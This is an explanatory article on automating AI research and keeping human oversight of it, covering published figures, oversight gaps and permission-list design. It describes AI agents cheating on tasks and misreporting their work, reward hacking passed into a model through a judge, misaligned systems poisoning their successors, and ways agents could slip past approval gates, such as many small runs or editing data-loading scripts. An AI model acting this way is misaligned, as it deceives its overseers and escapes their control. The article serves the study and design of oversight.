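# Automated AI research and development and the role of human oversight in it

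## What it means to automate AI research and to oversee it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now give much of this work to agents, which are AI systems that take many steps on their own to reach a goal, such as running code and reading the results. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, but they increasingly base these decisions on work that neither they nor a colleague did by hand, which makes oversight a problem in its own right.

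Definitions of automated AI research and development differ in scope. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Its definition covers any use of AI that speeds up work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. The definition in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes research on safety and security. The wider definition is more useful for oversight, because developers also use AI to build and run the tools that check other AI systems.

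### One project, from idea to training run

Suppose a developer wants its next model to write better code at the same training cost. A researcher suspects that the current model learned from too many badly written web pages, and wants to try filtering them out of the training data. The stages of such a project are roughly the ones that Chan and colleagues describe.

Someone first has to pick the filter over a dozen other ideas. Agents can suggest and rank candidates. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts. People still seem to do most of this stage themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of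 what the agents wrote as of August. That is weaker evidence of human control than it sounds, because a plan takes few words whoever writes it, and one sentence of advice about what to try first can redirect a month of work.

Next comes the design. The obvious experiment is to train two small models that differ only in their data, one on the filtered pages and one on the unfiltered ones, and to compare their scores on a set of programming problems. An agent can draft such a plan and generate data for it. On a small scale, agents have gone much further. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. (A workshop is a lower bar than the conference itself.)

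Coding is the stage that companies have automated most completely. According to the same paper, AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so an agent would almost certainly write the filter, the training script and the scoring script. But their coding skill is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports, from figures OpenAI released in November, that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model to produce answers).

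The 79% in that title refers to the stage after coding, when the experiment runs on many machines at once and needs monitoring for crashes and odd readings. Agents do this monitoring well. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company has largely automated training new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments that people direct. Agents have also taken over much of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

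Once the two scores come in, someone has to interpret them. Agents draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. Their known faults do the most damage at this stage, since AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, as Chan, Winter and their co-authors acknowledge. They also note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it takes the researchers hours or days.

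In the last stage, people decide whether to use the filter in the next large training run, which can take three months or more. OpenAI says that people there also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But agents may have written the experiment's code, analyzed its results and written the summary read by the person who approves the filter. An outsider can infer little from that approval about how much of the agents' work the person checked.

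### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

The filter project is partly automated. A person chose the goal and will make the final decision, and someone probably stepped in along the way. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company says it has now built a "research intern", its name for AI that completes clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days.

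Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. In its full form, this happens without human help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes it as a sequence in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. He reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

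Part of this loop already exists, since companies use their current models to build their next ones. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether this is an early stage of Good's process or a mundane extension of existing tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Chip design gives the second view some support, because better chips have long powered the software used to design the next chips, and no explosion followed. According to Chan, Winter and their co-authors, AI may differ in how much of the work it does to make its successor. A chip-design tool helps an engineer, while an agent that takes over a growing share of the engineer's tasks speeds up a growing share of the whole process. AISI adds that each generation of AI then also shapes the next one more.

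Partial and full automation differ in kind for oversight, although no sharp line separates them and developers tend to write about "progress toward" recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Partial automation still requires a person at some point in the work, and that person can refuse. Full automation removes that requirement, so humans have control only if someone deliberately builds it in. OpenAI, which is working towards an automated researcher by March 2028, states that it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely.

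### Oversight, and the gap between need and supply

Chan and colleagues, in the paper on measurement, define "oversight" more strictly than the common usage, which often means little more than that a person is present. In their definition, an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. An executive who can halt any experiment but cannot follow the results falls short of this definition, as does an engineer who follows every detail but has no say in what happens next. Understanding and control both come in degrees, so it is possible to ask how much oversight there is and whether it is enough.

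Three quantities help with that question. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the research process needs. It rises when the work contains more errors, when there is more work, or when each decision has larger consequences. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to oversee: people with the right expertise, their working hours, and their monitoring tools. The *oversight achieved* is what those people and tools actually do. It can fall well short of capacity, because a company may skip reviews to save money or time, or through plain negligence. The oversight gap is then

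oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved.

Nobody has a unit for these quantities, and people will disagree about the right level of demand, since review costs money and slows research. Chan and colleagues avoid that disagreement by asking only whether automation raises or lowers each quantity.

The simplest way automation can widen the oversight gap is by increasing the volume of work. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day to its shared code, each of which needs a review, and reviews them all, so the gap is zero. The team then starts using agents, and the number of changes rises to 200 a day. Better tools let the reviewers check 60 of them, but the other 140 go in unread. The team now reviews three times as many changes as before, but its oversight gap has grown from zero to 140 changes a day.

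Automation can also narrow the gap. A human researcher who tries four settings and writes up only the best may leave no record of the other three, whereas an agent leaves a full log of its commands and usually its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer. Chan and colleagues argue that these records make an agent's work easier to audit than equivalent human work. They add that a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with employees.

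Toner and colleagues expect the net effect to be less oversight. Their workshop participants granted that researchers could in principle supervise AI contributions closely, but thought that an automated process would in practice produce fewer outputs that people can read and leave less time to read them, because competition pushes companies to move fast. This is largely compatible with the point about logs, since an agent can leave a far more complete record than a person and still produce fewer documents that a colleague could read in an afternoon. Logs add to oversight capacity, but the gap narrows only if a person or a reliable monitoring system reviews them. Likewise, researchers could spend the hours that agents free up on oversight, or on making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight further.

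### Hidden errors, concealed risks and lost understanding

When the gap is wide, things go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. The filter project can show how they differ.

A **hidden error** is a mistake in code, data or analysis that the usual checks do not reveal. Suppose the training run on the unfiltered pages crashed one night, and when the agent restarted it, one setting went back to a default instead of the value the researcher had tuned. The resulting model was weaker than it should have been, so the filter seems to raise the score by three points. The code runs without error messages, the chart plots the scores correctly, and the restart appears on one line of a 40,000-line log.

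A **concealed risk** is a dangerous property of a model or process that tests fail to show, whether or not anything is deliberately hiding it. Now suppose the comparison was sound and the filter does help. The agent used an existing model as a judge to sort good pages from bad. Developers apply this technique to training data at massive scale, according to Toner and colleagues. The judge gave high marks to any program that passed its tests, including programs that recognised the test and printed the expected answer. The new model learned that trick along with much good programming. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task. If none of the developer's safety tests reveals the trick, the model passes them all and the risk stays concealed, though nobody lied or miscounted. Researchers also worry about a deliberate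 version, in which a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not want) "poisons" the development of its successor.

**Loss of understanding** means that no responsible person can explain how a system was built or why it was built that way. Here the comparison was fair and the model is harmless, but the agents produced sixty versions of the filter over a summer, and the one in use contains hundreds of rules whose purpose nobody on the team can state. The researcher who asked for it has moved to another company. When the finished model is unexpectedly bad at one programming language, nobody knows whether the filter is the cause or which rule would be safe to remove.

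A second team that repeats the comparison from scratch will probably catch the hidden error. The team could repeat it many times without noticing the model's trick, because the scores are correct. To expose a concealed risk, someone has to devise a new kind of test. Tests of the model also can't show whether the staff have lost understanding, so finding that out requires asking them questions.

In practice the three overlap, and lost understanding makes the other two worse. Chan and colleagues, in the paper on an intelligence explosion, warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems. It is the researcher who has restarted many failed runs by hand who would have spotted the wrong setting. OpenAI presents the empty office hours as the removal of a bottleneck, and they probably are, but office hours were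 also a place where people learned how experiments break.

### Who can oversee

The researcher who gave the agent its task is closest to the work, and can read the plan before the experiment starts, open the log, and ask why two training runs ended at different times. The research team is next closest. It reviews shared code and sets rules about what agents may do without being asked. Company leaders rarely look at a log, but they control the computing budget, the decisions to train and release models, and how much time their staff have for checking. Chan and colleagues' advice to companies in the measurement paper applies at this level. They recommend recording how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and keeping a list of the actions that agents may take without human approval.

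Outside assessors, such as non-profit research groups, private auditors and government testing bodies, know less about the system but are more independent. With public information alone, they can estimate how many researchers a company employs or how it divides its computing power. With access to the model, they could try tests that the developer never thought of, which is the best chance of catching something like the filter's concealed risk. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy summary from the research organisation where Alan Chan works, recommends embedding auditors inside the companies.

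Governments could exert the most control over any particular project, but they usually understand it least. They can require reports, set conditions for further development, or negotiate with other governments. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain's technical body, AISI, has so far offered advice rather than set rules. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

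Developers often use a new model in their own research before they release it, so an outside assessor who first sees the model at release may be seeing it after it has helped build the next one. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, write that mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's internal research or does not specify what the company must report. For now, a government that wanted to know how the filter was made would depend largely on what the developer chose to tell it.

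## Measuring how much of the work AI does

An overseer who wants to know how much research a company has handed to AI has to rely mostly on the company's own figures. Anthropic and OpenAI both published many such figures in 2026. They measure different things, from lines of code to benchmark scores, and almost all can rise for reasons that have little to do with AI taking over research.

### Code and agent time

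The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its agent Claude Code. Output per person also rose, with the typical engineer adding eight times as much code per day to the codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

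Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. The two figures also don't show how much code people still write. If Claude writes exactly 80% of eight times as much code, people write 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024, but if it writes 90%, they write only 0.8 times as much. Even a perfect count of code would cover only the coding stage of a project like the filter.

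Still, the eightfold rise in merged code may be some evidence about research as a whole. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and each piece of research takes a fixed amount of both. If agents made coding instantaneous, the researcher could finish twice as much research and would merge twice as much code. In that case, faster coding alone could not produce an eightfold rise. Either the rest of the work also sped up, or researchers now use more code for each result, or the code has become wordier.

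Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Every standard economic model he tried then implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. A commenter on the forum version of Kwa's note gave a plausible reason the inference could fail. With agents, the commenter's team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, the extra code works, but most of it goes into ideas that lead nowhere.

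OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday, and that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Recent data show use doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

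These are measures of input, so an agent that spends a night repeating the same failed fix adds to the total, as does a researcher who switches to a more expensive model. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. This does not show that OpenAI's research moved 50 times faster. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much over the same period, so a good part of the growth probably reflects a general change in office work at OpenAI.

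### Finished tasks and who chose them

Success rates are closer to what an overseer wants to know. In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by how long they would take a person. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The type of task mattered more than its length. The figure was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference code. An overseer who saw only an average might assign reviewers to the wrong tasks.

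OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise does not by itself show that agents became more capable. The success rate would go up if researchers stopped assigning work that agents do badly, and down if they began trusting agents with harder problems. The figures also depend on software to classify the outcomes and estimate how long a person would have needed.

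Anthropic's equivalent figure is higher. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing correction. This makes the measure hard to use for studying oversight, because an engineer who stops reading the agent's work also stops correcting it, and some of those sessions could then pass as successes.

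None of this shows who decided the task was worth doing. To study part of that question, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April. Anthropic chose moments where the human had gone wrong, so the scores do not show that the models have better judgment than its researchers, and the improvement between models is more informative than either score.

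Some people go further and ask how much of the research Claude "leads". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. The answer depends heavily on what "lead" means. In April, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Claude led that project if leading means designing the experiments, but on a stricter definition people led it, because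 they chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

"Fraction of work done by AI" has a related defect. Having AI changes what work a company does, as a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out. For example, Anthropic reports that in April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years, so without Claude, probably nobody would have done it. The fixes raise AI's share of the work even though AI took over no work that people were doing.

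### Asking researchers and timing them

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

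It is hard to know what the respondents meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, from every technical employee in each hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. A respondent could also have meant something much weaker, for example that a typical coding task now takes a quarter of the time.

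METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed the survey. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

A controlled trial avoids the problem by timing people. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. A commenter in a thread started by wunan on the forum LessWrong cited the trial as a reason to disbelieve later reports from AI companies that their staff had doubled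 their output.

The trial does not refute those reports, because its developers used older, much weaker tools and were not AI researchers. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the early results in February 2026. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered these data unreliable, because many developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Those are presumably the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the new trial probably understated the gain. Finding developers who will work without AI for a comparison gets harder as agents become more useful.

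The older trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. OpenAI's November survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, which may be an easier question to answer. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount. That suggests large benefits, although the question was hypothetical.

### How fast the models improve

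A company could also measure how quickly its models improve, without looking at tasks or staff opinions. METR did this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used for training), headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

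METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

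Other defensible ways of analysing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. dprkay replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. An outsider without the internal scores could therefore have missed the acceleration, or at least had little reason to be confident in it.

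METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but it thinks other factors played a part in late 2025. Readers cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

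The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread that began in 2024). OpenAI's models had a similar break in their trend in 2024. The slope roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which train by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's models show one such break, about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic's break came from adopting the same training method later. I think this is a good objection to crediting AI on the basis of the public scores. It does not dispute the doubling itself, and METR may have been able to answer it with the evidence that it could not publish.

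If METR's guesses are right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That fits taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster because of AI, but probably not twice as fast as it would be without it, as Benzinga (2026) reported. A total speed-up of 2 with an AI contribution of 1.7 is consistent with that statement. The difference matters because a company's promised thresholds may depend on which number it uses.

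A doubling of progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Call the old contributions to growth *c* and *s*. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and total progress doubles, then algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *k* such that

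c + ks = 2(c + s), which gives k = 2 + c/s.

If compute used to contribute half as much as algorithms, *k* is 2.5, and if they contributed equally, it is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by *k*², which is between 4 and 9. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

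She calls this very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain. I would not put much weight on the agreement, because people estimated their own speed so poorly in METR's first trial. The calculation is more useful as a warning against reading "twice as fast" as a modest change in how people work. However, METR found that AI does not yet produce major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers had seen hints that it soon might.

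### Combining the measures

Because each figure can mislead, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to use together in their paper on measurement. Many serve more than one purpose, and the table gives the main examples.

| What they track | Metrics include | Related published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials comparing people with and without AI; staff surveys; AI use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; headcount; distribution of compute; capital share; AI permission lists | Anthropic's survey; OpenAI's spending on agents |
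| Pace of progress, including safety relative to capabilities | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials; staff surveys; headcount | METR's estimate of about twofold |
| Oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; permission lists; subversion incidents; retrospectives on how well oversight worked | OpenAI's data on human interventions |

Capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things like computing power rather than staff. A permission list records what agents may do without human approval. In a subversion incident, an AI system undermines the work or the controls on it. A retrospective re-examines finished work to find defects that reviewers missed.

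The easiest metrics to collect mostly measure the extent of automation. A company already knows its headcount and how it divides its compute, for example. Retrospectives take the most effort because someone has to recheck work that everyone considers finished. So a company that starts with the easiest metrics will learn much more about how much work AI does than about whether anyone is catching its mistakes.

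Chan and colleagues' example of a useful combination is AI use in high-stakes decisions together with defects in AI-written research. A rise in the first could be harmless, or even good, if the AI's analysis is better than what people had before. A rise in the second could come from minor scripts, or from reviewers looking harder. Now suppose that AI analysis informs 10 of a company's 100 major decisions in a year, and that 2% of such analyses contain a serious defect that review misses. On average, 0.2 decisions a year rest on a bad analysis. If the numbers rise to 50 decisions and 6%, the average is 3. AI use grew fivefold and the defect rate threefold, but the number of badly founded decisions grew fifteenfold. (This assumes one analysis per decision, and that the defect rate is the same for major decisions as for everything else. A company would need to check the second assumption in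 particular.)

None of the published figures directly measures human understanding, though a few provide indirect evidence of it. The frequent human interventions in OpenAI's longer tasks mean someone was following at least part of the work, but a person can restart a stuck agent without knowing why it got stuck. Anthropic reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often, which could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Many of its staff also believe Claude's code is now about as good as human code, and the company's standard for good code includes whether another engineer can understand it. Even if engineers could understand the code, however, they may not be reading it closely enough to do so.

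Data on researchers' time would be more useful if companies separated the hours people spend reading agents' work from the hours they spend starting new work. OpenAI has published some data on time, but divided it by research area. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September. In Anthropic's account, the most direct evidence about how well people understand the work is one employee's remark about the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

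## Choosing which decisions people must make

A company that uses AI agents has to decide which of their actions need a person's approval. It could require approval before every command, at a few important points, only when something looks wrong, or never. It can also combine these arrangements. For example, it might let agents run freely inside a small experiment but require two people to approve the result before anyone uses it.

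### Four levels of involvement

The closest supervision, and in principle the most control, comes from having a person approve every action before the agent takes it. The person sees one command at a time, usually with the agent's stated reason, and can stop any of them. If the filter project takes 300 commands and the researcher spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take 100 minutes, almost all of it spent on harmless commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the likely result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even an alert researcher might have allowed the command that restarted the crashed training run with the wrong setting, because restarting a crashed run is normal.

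An approval gate halts work until a named person or body agrees that it may continue. The approver sees a finished piece of work, such as a plan or a set of results, and can stop the next stage but cannot undo the last one. Gates work badly when the approver gets too little information or gets it in the wrong order. In the filter project, the approver would see a chart with a three-point gain and would probably never open the log that records the restart. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy is for approvers to write down their view first, for instance by noting how large a gain a filter like this should produce before they look at the chart.

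Under supervision by exception, work continues unless someone intervenes. The person supervising sees alerts and perhaps a dashboard. They can stop anything in principle, but in practice they stop only what sets off an alarm, and only if they react in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work against agents that act at superhuman speed, especially when their actions are irreversible. Some faults also set off no alarm, so a day without alerts does not prove that all is well. The bad restart, for example, produced no error message. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to test whether overseers still catch them.

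In a closed loop, the result of one experiment determines the next without a person choosing it. People see the final product or a report on it. They can reject the product or cut off the computing power, but they learn of individual decisions too late to stop them. Their main influence comes earlier, when they design the loop. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, already describes his work this way, as quoted by O'Reilly: "My job is to write loops". If the goal or the scoring rule is slightly wrong, each round builds on the mistake of the one before.

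Companies are moving down this list. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Cherny's ranking of stages of AI adoption, which puts Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people handle only the exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

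Anthropic also reported that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person could do all of this without understanding the work. A task would count towards the 26% whether the supervisor read every result closely or only checked that the tests passed.

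### A permission list for a small lab

A company can turn these choices into a policy by writing a permission list, which records what agents may do without approval. In Chan and colleagues' proposal, the list also states what human review, if any, each action needs. A company with research agents already has to decide what they can access, so much of the list may already exist in scattered settings.

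Suppose a lab of twelve people has 200 AI chips, which give it 33,600 chip-hours a week. Its list might look like this. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which others can review before it is merged.)

| Action | What agents may do alone | What needs approval | Who approves, and what they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code | Edit and run code in a separate copy | Merging it into the shared code | A colleague who did not assign the task; the pull request and test results |
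| Start a small run (up to 100 chip-hours) | Start it, if all agents together stay under 3,000 chip-hours a week | Exceeding the weekly total | The researcher who assigned the task; the runs so far and their results |
| Change training data | Make a changed copy and test it in small runs | Using it in a model that others will use | The person in charge of data; the rule in plain words, with 200 random pages it kept and 200 it removed |
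| Start a large run | Draft the plan and estimate the cost | Starting the run | The head of research and someone from another project; the raw scores, the settings and every restart |
| Deploy internally | Nothing | Giving the model to staff or to other agents | The head of the lab and the person in charge of safety; test results, and the tools and data the model could reach |

The approvals get stricter as mistakes become harder to reverse. Agents can test data filters freely on small models that the lab soon deletes, because a bad filter does little harm there. Internal deployment needs the most senior approval because the new model would immediately start writing code and data for other models, and that work would remain even if the lab later withdrew the model.

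The information approvers see matters as much as who they are. The list of restarts gives them a chance to catch the filter project's hidden error. The sample of kept pages might expose the concealed risk, which is that the filter favoured programs that recognise a test and print the expected answer. For that to happen, the sample must include such a program and the person in charge of data must recognise it. If 1% of the kept pages contain one, a random sample of 200 will include at least one about 87% of the time. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to about 18%.

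A careless list would let agents get around the gates. Without the weekly limit, an agent could start a thousand small runs and use as much computing power as a large one. An agent allowed to edit code could also change the script that loads the training data, which has the same effect as changing the data. The lab should therefore define each action by its effect rather than by the command that produces it. It should also require approval for changes to the scoring scripts, the monitoring tools or the permission list.

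Chan and colleagues note that a permission list records policy, while other metrics record what people and agents actually do. If the head of research approves sixty large runs in a row after reading each request for a minute, the approval is a formality. The lab could track how long reviews take and how often approvers refuse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure.

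### What human steps cost

Every approval can make agents wait. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to its own organisation, gives the cost. Let *h* be the share of the original working time taken by steps that people still do at their old speed, and let *s* be how many times faster agents do the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and agents do their part 50 times as fast. If people keep 10 days of the work, agents finish the other 90 days' worth in 1.8 days, so the project takes 11.8 days and runs about 8.5 times as fast as before. If people keep only 2 days of the work, the project takes just under 4 days and runs about 25 times as fast.

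In the 11.8-day version, the agents are idle for 10 days while they wait for people. Making the agents 500 times as fast instead of 50 would raise the speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.8. Keeping the original agents and cutting the human share from 10% to 2% would triple the speed-up.

The temptation to remove people from the process also grows as agents improve. If agents are 5 times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 10% to 2% makes the whole project 1.3 times as fast. If agents are 500 times as fast, the same cut makes it 4.6 times as fast. So with each faster generation of agents, a company that keeps people in the process gives up more speed relative to a competitor that removes them. Even a manager who is careful about safety can feel this temptation, because speeding up a project means looking for its slowest step.

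At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once agents produced more code. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that develop software with Claude, says that planning, review and deployment still run at human speed, and that controls designed for all-human work become "intractable". It still recommends keeping people in the loop. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that oversight can impose burdens that undermine agents' main selling point, their ability to operate autonomously.

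A lab can reduce the human share either by giving reviewers better tools, so that they reach equally sound decisions in less time, or by having them read less. Both raise the speed-up by the same amount, so a lab that measures only speed will not notice which one it has chosen.

However, the calculation assumes that every step waits for the one before. Agents can work on a second project while someone reviews the first. Some steps, such as large training runs, also take a long time whoever does them. A full day of review adds only about 1% to a 13-week run, while a ten-minute approval makes a two-minute experiment take six times as long. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest for small, frequent decisions, and a lab can carefully review its largest runs with little delay. Its engineers may still resent these reviews, because they notice a day of waiting more than a 1% delay.

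### Competing views on required involvement

The strictest well-known rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued in Beijing, would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves, or creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, "without explicit human approval and assistance". According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the prominent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

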